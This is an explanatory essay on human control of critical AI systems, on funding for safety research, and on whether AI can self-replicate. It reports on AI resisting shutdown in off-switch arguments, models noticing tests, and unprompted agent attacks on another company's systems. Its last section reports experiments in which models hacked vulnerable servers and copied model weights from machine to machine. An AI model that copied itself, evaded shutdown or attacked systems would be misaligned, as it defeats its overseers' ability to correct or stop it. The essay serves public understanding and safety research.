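# Should Humans Keep Control of Critical AI Systems, and Who Should Pay for Safety Research?

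## What do human control, critical AI systems and safety research mean?

Human control of AI is the power of people to direct, correct and stop AI systems. It matters most where a failure could be catastrophic. The methods for controlling very capable systems are unfinished, which raises the question of who should pay for the research. Engineers, philosophers, military lawyers and diplomats have all worked on parts of the problem, and they sometimes use the same words differently.

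### Models, weights and agents

Most leading AI systems today run on a neural network, software in which many simple units connect in layers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights largely determine what the network does with a given input. Developers show the network billions or trillions of examples, and a training algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The trained network is an AI model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers cannot fully predict what a model will do, because its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. The weights are a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough of the right chips can run the model.

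An AI system is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful content. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses models such as GPT-5. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, plan towards goals, carry out tasks with many steps and affect its surroundings, for example by creating files, doing things on the web or passing jobs to other agents. Frontier companies are those that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

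### Critical AI systems

A critical AI system is one whose failure or misuse could kill many people, disable essential services or do irreversible harm. Whether a system is critical depends more on its use than on its technology, since the same model can be used to edit a memo or to help sort radar signals. Bengio and colleagues refer to the "criticality" of the systems and processes an AI interacts with, and give energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms as examples.

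Nuclear early warning is the clearest case. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, according to *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026). In that time, people have to establish whether a warning is true and decide how to respond. Those who favour using AI for this task hope it would read sensor data faster and leave leaders more time. Such a system would only advise, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. But bad advice could still lead to a nuclear strike. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses this episode to illustrate the danger of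 immature or poorly tested systems.

An AI system that runs a power grid would be critical because hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks all need electricity.

Agents that help a frontier company develop its next model are a less obvious example. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams at OpenAI had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. Even when agents succeeded at a task lasting four to eight hours, they had usually needed a person to step in at least once. A failed experiment doesn't kill anyone, but a fault in the research could end up in a model that other people rely on. Casper and Mindermann add that developers now automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight, so staff may struggle to verify the checks themselves. Whether this use is critical therefore depends on how powerful the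 next model turns out to be.

The "high-risk" category in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one attempt to distinguish critical AI systems from others in law. The Act bases providers' duties on the level of risk.

### Four powers, and where the loop comes in

Human control of an AI system can mean the power to set its goal, approve a particular action before it happens, correct the system afterwards, or shut it down.

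Setting a trained model's goal is harder than it sounds. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned a different goal from the one the researchers intended, but the difference didn't show until the coin moved. Trained models therefore need correction, which may mean retraining them, changing their instructions or taking away some of their permissions. Shutting a system down prevents further harm from it but doesn't fix the underlying problem.

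Diplomats have drawn up a similar list for weapons. According to a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, as summarised by Su and colleagues, operators need to be able to exercise judgement; limit the tasks, targets, duration, area and scale of use; change the objectives; and interrupt or deactivate the system.

One party can hold some of these powers and lack others. A grid operator that buys its AI from a supplier can switch the system off but probably cannot retrain it. According to OpenAI's account in Fortune, people at the company set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. This gives them control over goals and stopping, and some approval over large decisions, but it does not mean that a person approves each action an agent takes.

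The common phrases about a "loop" describe where a person stands at the moment of action:

- With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action.
- With a human *on the loop*, the system acts unless the person watching steps in, so the power that counts is the power to interrupt.
- With the human *off the loop*, nobody takes part at the time of action. People can still have set the goal beforehand and can still correct the system later.

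In practice, people use these phrases more loosely than this. Su and colleagues found that states lack shared definitions of them, so two governments can both promise "human control" and mean different arrangements. Some American officials and analysts also think "in the loop" is misleading for weapons, because it suggests that a person stays in contact with the weapon from launch to impact, which is almost technically impossible.

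### Meaningful human control

A person can be in the loop and make no difference. For example, someone might formally approve every action by pressing a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, can reduce a trained officer to much the same role. Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for what is missing in such cases, and it spread well before anyone had worked out what it required.

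The most developed account of human control comes from the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an act if it came from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. An agoraphobic person who sees someone in trouble on the street and knows that helping would be right, but cannot go out, fails this test because their behaviour does not follow the reasons they recognise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to people and machines taken together, and derive two necessary conditions for human control.

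The *tracking* condition for human control requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system must be one that would report children if they were there and none if they were not. A correct report on one occasion is not enough, because the system could be right by luck. The system doesn't have to be perfect, and one that works with probabilities can meet the condition if people set a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose.

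One example of failure is an image classifier that had learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Its good results did not reveal this error, so a high test score alone cannot establish tracking.

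The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person among those who design, deploy or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Suppose that the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but, because they lack training, think it more capable than it is. Both kinds of understanding exist within the organisation, but no single person has both, so the condition fails even though nobody meant any harm.

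A case would meet both conditions if a commander knew a weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, accepted responsibility for it, followed a proper targeting procedure and sent it only where it would behave as intended. The weapon could then attack without anyone approving the last step, so meaningful control is compatible, in principle, with a human off the loop. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently have the understanding this requires, and they do not think a written procedure can supply it.

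Under their definition, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack for that reason, has meaningful control of it. The weapon is doing what a responsible human wants, and the human is guilty. Meaningful control is therefore necessary for good use but does not guarantee it. The definition also leaves open whether the system should follow the operator's, the designer's or the legislator's reasons, so people who accept it can still disagree about a particular machine.

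Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for severe scenarios, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and not for the ordinary misbehaviour of current systems. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. In a rogue deployment, AI agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. This is not necessarily a loss of control, since people may find the agents and stop them. Self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, would make AI systems harder to stop, and researchers now test for it.

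### Safety research and capability research

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and includes understanding, testing and correcting them. Capability research aims to make them able to do more. Casper and Mindermann, whose document draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, say safety research aims to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". They divide it into assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, monitoring and intervening once a system exists, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. "Alignment" means shaping an AI to have the intended behaviour, goals and values. These researchers often use "control" to mean only monitoring and intervening, which is narrower than the four powers.

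Safety research and capability research overlap, as work on the "chain of thought" shows. This is the text in which some models work through intermediate steps before they give an answer. Developers trained models to produce it because it improved results on hard problems, especially in mathematics, coding and science, which makes it capability research. But people overseeing a model can also read this text. Evaluators have found passages in it that mention the possibility of a test, which matters because test results are supposed to show that the model is safe. Casper and Mindermann count keeping these chains honest and readable among the research priorities for preventing loss of control. A team that improves chains of thought may therefore be doing both kinds of research at once, and any figure for what the world spends on safety depends on how such work is classified.

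### From Wiener's warning to the question of money

The concern about control is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing and I. J. Good both raised it, and Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out at length in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). Machines had already learned to beat their programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, but Wiener worried less about their intelligence than their speed. People might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished. An off switch would not solve this, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the situation to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the brain receives no information about the body's position. If people cannot intervene in time, he argued,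 they must be sure they gave the machine the purpose they really want. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons, after training on war games whose rules for victory might not include national survival.

States have discussed human control of autonomous weapons in United Nations forums since 2014. Concern about general-purpose AI revived as the systems improved, and it reached heads of government in 2023. The declaration from that year's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England listed issues of control among the risks of frontier AI, and the summit led to the series of scientific reports that Bengio chairs. AI companies have made public statements too. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, says that no one should deploy superintelligent systems, those far beyond human ability, without being able to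 align and control them, and that "this requires more technical work".

Control and funding are connected. If nobody yet knows how to keep control of very capable systems, a demand for control is also a demand for research. Not deploying such systems would satisfy the demand too, but somebody would still have to find out which systems people can control. The gap affects current systems as well. Bengio and colleagues judge that no current technique can ensure the reliability that critical uses require. Casper and Mindermann conclude that the science does not adequately cover some severe risks and that both public and private investment should grow. Many of their contributors do this research for a living. That is a reason to look at the evidence before accepting the size of the need, but it hardly shows that the need is imaginary.

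It is less clear who should pay for safety research. Some of it comes close to what economists call a public good, something that one party can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A published method for testing whether a model hides its abilities would help every developer, including those that contributed nothing. Aircraft makers already share safety information while competing for the same customers, and Casper and Mindermann think AI companies and governments could do the same. But sharing results does not settle whether companies, governments or foundations should pay for the research.

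## Why should humans keep the final say over high-stakes AI?

Research on controlling AI is worth paying for only if people have good reason to keep control. If a machine makes better decisions than the people watching it, it is not obvious why they should be able to overrule it. The main arguments for human control concern correcting mistakes, the difficulty of regaining lost control, responsibility for harm, and the legitimacy of public decisions. They rest on different premises, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

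### Correcting mistakes

A machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is harder to reach once somebody has turned the machine off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a simple game between a robot and a person to show what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

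The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot does not. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person. This is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A person who judges correctly allows the action if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

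Waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero, so it is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

The result depends on the robot wanting what is good for the person but being unsure what that is, and on the person judging well. If the robot is already certain, it learns nothing by waiting for the person to decide, and any human error makes waiting a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

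The game models the robot's incentives, but because the robot and the person want the same outcome, a designer can use the same calculation to decide whether a human check is worthwhile. Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. If the person errs at a rate e, both by blocking good actions and by allowing bad ones, waiting is worth 9.5(1 − e) − e, or 9.5 − 10.5e. This beats acting at once only if e is below about 9.5 per cent. The person can therefore err almost twice as often as the machine, which is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and still be worth consulting, because a bad action loses twice what a good one gains.

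Larger losses change the comparison:

| Loss if the action is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is best while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | about 9.5% |
| 190 | 0 | 9.5 − 19e | 50% |
| 1,000 | −40.5 | 9.5 − 59.5e | about 16% |
| 10,000 | −490.5 | 9.5 − 509.5e | about 1.9% |

Up to a point, higher stakes strengthen the case for a human check, and even a person with poor judgement is better than the machine acting alone. Beyond that point, human approval should be compared with not using the machine at all. With a possible loss of 1,000, human approval is better than leaving the machine off only if the person errs less than about 16 per cent of the time. With a possible loss of 10,000, the person must err less than 2 per cent of the time. Adding a human overseer therefore doesn't make every dangerous machine reasonable to deploy.

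A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, which is kinder to human oversight of catastrophic decisions. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that waiting beats the robot's next best option by

σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of permission rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is the better choice when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions closely track what is at stake. How well real overseers do has to be measured, and automation bias is one reason to expect them to do worse than the model assumes. Designers could make a robot more deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful,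 and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

A harder objection is that a person with perfect judgment may still lack the facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that deletes files. The person observes only whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant observes only which version the deletion code suits. The four combinations are equally likely. Matching code gains 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for 2.0 crashes a computer running 1.0 and loses 5, while code for 1.0 fails harmlessly on 2.0 and loses 1. If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, the average rises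 to 1.75. Even an assistant with exactly the person's goals can therefore do better by sometimes not asking.

But the assistant in this example still asks about the code that could crash the computer, and acts without asking only when the worst result is a loss of 1. The example is therefore a stronger argument against requiring approval for every action than against requiring it for dangerous ones. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. In the file example, the average payoff would then be 2, higher than under either policy. However, real systems may handle far more data than anyone can absorb, and Garber and colleagues find that limited communication between the AI and the person can lead the AI to defer less.

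All of this assumes an AI that already tries to serve human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an AI is a difficult open problem, and proposes changing a system's goal, whatever it is, so that the system accepts updates and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a set of goals with a similar guarantee in a version of Garber's game. These are mathematical designs, and a proof about a game does not show that a trained model has those goals. Doubt about a machine's goals is another reason to want an off switch, but also a reason not to rely on the machine to leave the switch working.

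Some philosophers think the danger of AI resisting shutdown is overstated. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that staying switched on would help an AI pursue many goals taken singly, but notes that it may have several, including human welfare, and that a catastrophe would set many of them back. Such an AI might therefore accept shutdown in the cases that matter most. Thorstad compares it to a dog that wants to eat something foul but drops it when asked. Thorstad also argues that technical fixes for shutdown resistance carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance. If Thorstad is right about how an AI would respond to shutdown, the off switch will be easier to keep working than many fear and may need less research, but that isn't a reason to do without it.

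### Keeping the choice open

People who keep control of an AI system can give it up later, but they may not be able to regain control once they lose it. Economists have studied a similar problem in land use. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wild land when nobody can restore it afterwards and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. Leaving the land alone preserves both choices, which has extra value if the planner expects to learn more. A planner who compares only average benefits overlooks this value and may decide to build. The OECD lists the conditions for this "quasi-option value" as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk should count it.

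Suppose a government could permanently hand a task to an AI system that has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. Compared with keeping people in charge, the handover gains 10 a year if the system is sound and loses 70 a year if it is not. The average gain is 2 a year, so an immediate handover is worth 4 over two years. Suppose also that a year of testing would reveal whether the system is sound. Waiting gains nothing in the first year, but in the second the government hands over the task only if the system is sound. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, compared with 4 for an immediate handover.

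If the government could take the task back after a year, an immediate handover would be worth 2 + 9 = 11 and be the better choice. The risk is the same in both versions, but waiting is right in the first because nobody can undo the handover.

A handover can also become hard to reverse even if nobody intends it to. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites research showing that people's skills fade when automation takes over. An airline or a grid operator may still have the legal right to return to manual operation but no longer have the staff who could do it.

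The main objection is that keeping control can also do irreversible damage. The OECD makes the general point that policy costs may be permanent, for example when a firm has bought equipment with only one use. With AI, the harm could include the deaths of patients while a better diagnostic system sits unused. In the example above, if a year's delay did further irreparable harm worth more than 5, the government should hand over control at once.

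Option value is therefore one quantity to weigh against others, and it matters most when a mistake would end any chance of later correction. A government that delays a handover can change its mind next year, but it can't reverse a handover once it has lost control of the system, even if both mistakes do the same harm in the first year. That difference matters a great deal for an AI that could resist correction and hardly at all for one that schedules hospital appointments. Most handovers can also be partial. *Information and the concept of option value* finds that some of the theory's conclusions need modification when a planner can develop part of the land. With AI, people may learn more from a small, reversible trial than from waiting, especially where faults appear only in use.

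The argument also fails if nobody learns anything during the delay. Without the year of testing, the government in the example would have to hand over control a year later with the same odds. Waiting would be worth only 2, compared with 4 for acting at once. Anyone who defends a pause on these grounds needs to explain who will do the research in the meantime and who will pay for it.

### Someone to answer for the harm

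When a machine hurts someone, people usually blame the operator if it worked as specified and the manufacturer if it didn't. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, traces this practice to the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control here means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. The principle comes from Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory is also the basis of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful control. An operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user because it describes what the machine will do.

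No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A system that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone built it badly. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve the blame.

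In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war through a hypothetical case in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers could neither predict nor control what it would choose after learning from experience, and may have warned the buyer of its limits. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that would mean something to the victims' families. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but too young to bear the guilt.

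Sparrow holds that someone must be answerable for each death in war. Killing people without that accountability treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. If nobody can fairly answer for what a weapon does, armies should not use it. Sparrow thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but fast combat and vulnerable communication links will push armies to drop the requirement. Even before then, approval may not be enough. A pilot who fires because an AI has labelled an aircraft hostile relies on a judgement the pilot had no time to check.

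Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that respect for people requires an individual to be responsible for every death in war. They think the important question is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly. Societies do accept some harms for which nobody is to blame. Matthias gives the example of a rover lost on Mars because of a sandstorm and slow radio signals, and notes that taxes and insurance can spread the cost of such accidents. This is a good reply to the claim that somebody must always be guilty. It is less convincing when deaths follow from choices about design or deployment, because compensation doesn't explain those choices to victims' families, and a company that only pays premiums has less reason to change them.

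Elish worries that a human overseer appointed to fill the gap will take the blame without having had control. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had let a problem with clogged filters continue for weeks. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they needed to lower it. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped, so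 it sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other planes, but American news reports concentrated on the crew.

The same pattern appeared in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had been looking down, but Elish objects that the designers and managers who shaped the situation escape the same scrutiny. She doesn't claim that operators in such cases are blameless.

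Fear of blame can also make people worse at overseeing AI. Amoroso and colleagues note that a military officer who overrides an AI's advice will take the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who follows bad advice can blame the AI. Agreeing with the AI is therefore safer for the officer's career.

Human operators do not always become crumple zones. After the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, lawsuits and headlines targeted the manufacturer and its software. Investigators had spent months on the causes before the story broke, and the technicians had had no way to see the fault. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. The objection succeeds against appointing overseers in name only, but it leaves open Matthias and Sparrow's question of who should answer for the harm.

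The person responsible will often be someone other than the operator. Matthias discusses a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. Requiring a specialist to confirm each diagnosis would defeat its purpose. But someone still decides to introduce the machine and judges what evidence of its accuracy is enough, and someone can check how its patients fare. Those people have the kind of knowledge and power that make it fair to blame them.

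### Decisions people can understand and contest

Citizens might reject a machine's authority over them even if it decided better than any official and a competent person agreed to answer for it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. The term doesn't imply that machines have seized power. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing the scope for both.

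The argument follows one by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by the wise, or "epistocracy". If good outcomes are what make a decision legitimate, and some people know better than others how to reach them, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund replies that those who exercise power must also be able to justify it by reasons that the people subject to it can understand. Danaher thinks this applies even more strongly to machines, whose reasoning may be impossible for anyone to understand.

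Danaher does think outcomes matter. A court that found the truth by mistreating witnesses would be illegitimate, but so would a respectful procedure that clearly led to bad decisions. A machine's accuracy therefore counts in its favour, but accuracy alone doesn't make its decisions legitimate.

Amazon's warehouses show how people can lose their understanding of a system they work with. An algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side and workers can find nothing without the algorithm's directions. The workers know roughly what the system is for, which may be enough in a warehouse. Danaher thinks it is not enough when the state uses force against people, for example to collect taxes, because treating citizens as equals means letting them examine the factors behind a decision, though not every technical detail. Secrecy laws, trade secrets, machine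 learning and the complex connections between the programs behind many results all make this harder.

Danaher sets out a serious case for the other side. Understaffed tax agencies miss evasion that an algorithm could find, and the recovered revenue would pay for public services. In some fields, algorithms predict better than experts. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, argues that automation can protect minorities from biased officials, and suggests that privileged people may prefer human discretion because it favours them. Danaher points out that programmers can build bias into a system too, but concludes that rejecting these systems altogether would give up too much.

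Human review may not restore legitimacy either. European data protection law of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions made by automated processing alone, but few citizens or judges could assess a complex algorithm themselves. They would depend on specialists, so rule by algorithm (algocracy) would become rule by experts (epistocracy). Danaher finds that no single remedy is enough, though a combination might be.

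This pessimism seems too strong for many decisions. People don't need to understand a program's code to challenge its decisions about them. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, whose proposal Danaher discusses, would give people notice that an algorithm has targeted them, a chance to examine the evidence and the logic, and an appeal to an impartial judge. Courts already handle medical and engineering evidence this way, though imperfectly. Voters can also choose a system's goals without following its calculations. If a power shortage forces a grid operator to cut someone off, the public can debate whether hospitals, homes or factories should come first, but it has little to contribute on how to keep the current stable from one second to the next. The legitimacy argument is therefore much stronger for public control of priorities than for public control of the engineering.

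### How much control the arguments require

None of these arguments requires a person to approve everything an AI system does. An AI could balance supply and demand on a power grid all day without anyone approving its adjustments. Under the argument from correction, a person would have to approve rare actions that could do great damage, such as disconnecting a city, provided that the person had the relevant information and made few enough mistakes to improve on the alternatives. Otherwise, the operator should not give the AI that power. Under the argument from irreversibility, the operator would need to keep a working way to take back the grid, with staff who still practise running it by hand, and be especially cautious about any step that would remove this ability.

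Responsibility requires someone who understood the system's limits and had the authority to restrict or withdraw it. This could be the executive who approved its use, but should not be a night-shift operator with thirty seconds to react. Legitimacy requires public rules about whose power is cut first, an explanation for the people affected, and a way for them to appeal. Most of this happens before or after the machine acts. But a nuclear launch is a single act that nobody can undo, with more at stake than any other, and all four arguments support having a human decide whether to launch.

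## Can AI systems already copy themselves or escape human control?

An off switch works only if it reaches every machine running an AI system. If the system can copy itself, people have to find and disable each copy, and any they miss may make more. In tests since 2025, some AI models have set up working copies of themselves on other machines without human help, though the machines were poorly defended and the researchers had told the models to do it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, though nobody had told them to. Neither the tests nor the attack produced a population of copies that people could not shut down.

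To escape human control on its own, an AI system would need both the capability to escape and the propensity to try. Most replication tests instruct the model to copy itself, so they measure only capability. Capability alone is still a concern, because a criminal could launch the system and instruct it to copy itself.

### Why copies are hard to shut down

The largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and turn them off. Small "open-weight" models are harder to contain because anyone can download their weights and no company controls where they run (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

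In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that an AI system copying itself across cheap household devices would spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. It would still be hard to remove. If the number doubled every three days and defenders cleaned 99 of every 100 infected devices in a single sweep, the copies would return to their old number in about 20 days. To keep the number level, defenders would have to clean about a fifth of the infected devices every day. Closing the security flaw that the copies relied on would work better, provided that the devices still receive updates.

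Having many copies can also make up for each copy being unreliable. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test of an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, in an isolated virtual network. Individual attacks often failed, but the worm kept spreading because other copies continued to attack the machines that were hard to infect.

### Early tests of capability

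In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that test the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's control, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but could do many of the steps involved and were improving rapidly. AISI found that models were good at obtaining computing power but bad at copying themselves onto it and keeping access to it.

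In RepliBench's best-known result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. A model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of single attempts would also meet that threshold. AISI also pointed out that a model could pass every part of the test and still fail to replicate itself from start to finish.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, led by Xudong Pan, tested the whole copying process instead. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and produced a working copy in 70 per cent of trials. But the researchers had given it direct access to the machine that would receive the copy, which made the task much like installing software. The result did not show whether a model could get into a machine it had no permission to use.

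### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested hacking and self-replication together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) placed an agent on one machine in an isolated network and a deliberately flawed web application on another. They gave the agent a single instruction to break into the second machine and install a working model there, along with the software that lets a model act as an agent. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

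| Model | Runs without a refusal | Runs with a working copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 | 9 | 19% |
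| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The rise from 6 to 81 per cent is too large to be chance. Even with so few runs, the true rate for Opus 4 is unlikely to be above about 18 per cent, and the true rate for Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be below about 65 per cent. Little of the gain came from better hacking, since Opus 4 already took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. But it transferred the weights in only 8 of them, while Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. The newer model was mainly better at moving a very large file and getting a model to run from it.

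However, the Claude and GPT models did not copy their own weights, although the Qwen models did. Claude and GPT run on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's weights to install. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another company's model on a vulnerable machine. To replicate itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to take its own weights from Anthropic.

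The success rates also leave out refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and its success rate falls to 15 per cent if those count as failures. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and their refusals depended on how the researchers worded the task, which makes them a weak safeguard.

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, they gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it.

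That chain shows what is possible, and separate laboratory runs with the larger Qwen3.5-122B give a better idea of how often it would happen. The researchers started each round from a copy that already worked. Excluding refusals, the model succeeded in 19 per cent of runs in the first round, 9 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three rounds. An escaped copy could try many times, though. At 6 per cent per attempt, it would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. The population would grow only if copies averaged more than one successor each before somebody removed them.

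Real targets would usually be harder to attack than Palisade's, each of which had a single, fairly simple flaw and none of the defences that companies normally add, such as intrusion detection. The models were also told which target to attack, whereas an escaped system would have to find one. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought that the new part was the speed of improvement. That seems right, because the success rates depend heavily on the targets, but the models can be compared with each other since they all faced the same one.

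### Smaller models on cheap devices

Palisade's copies needed servers with expensive AI chips, which limits where they could run. In experiments published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman tested whether replication was possible without such servers. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. (Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights.) The model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 400-token answer would take about 17 minutes. In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

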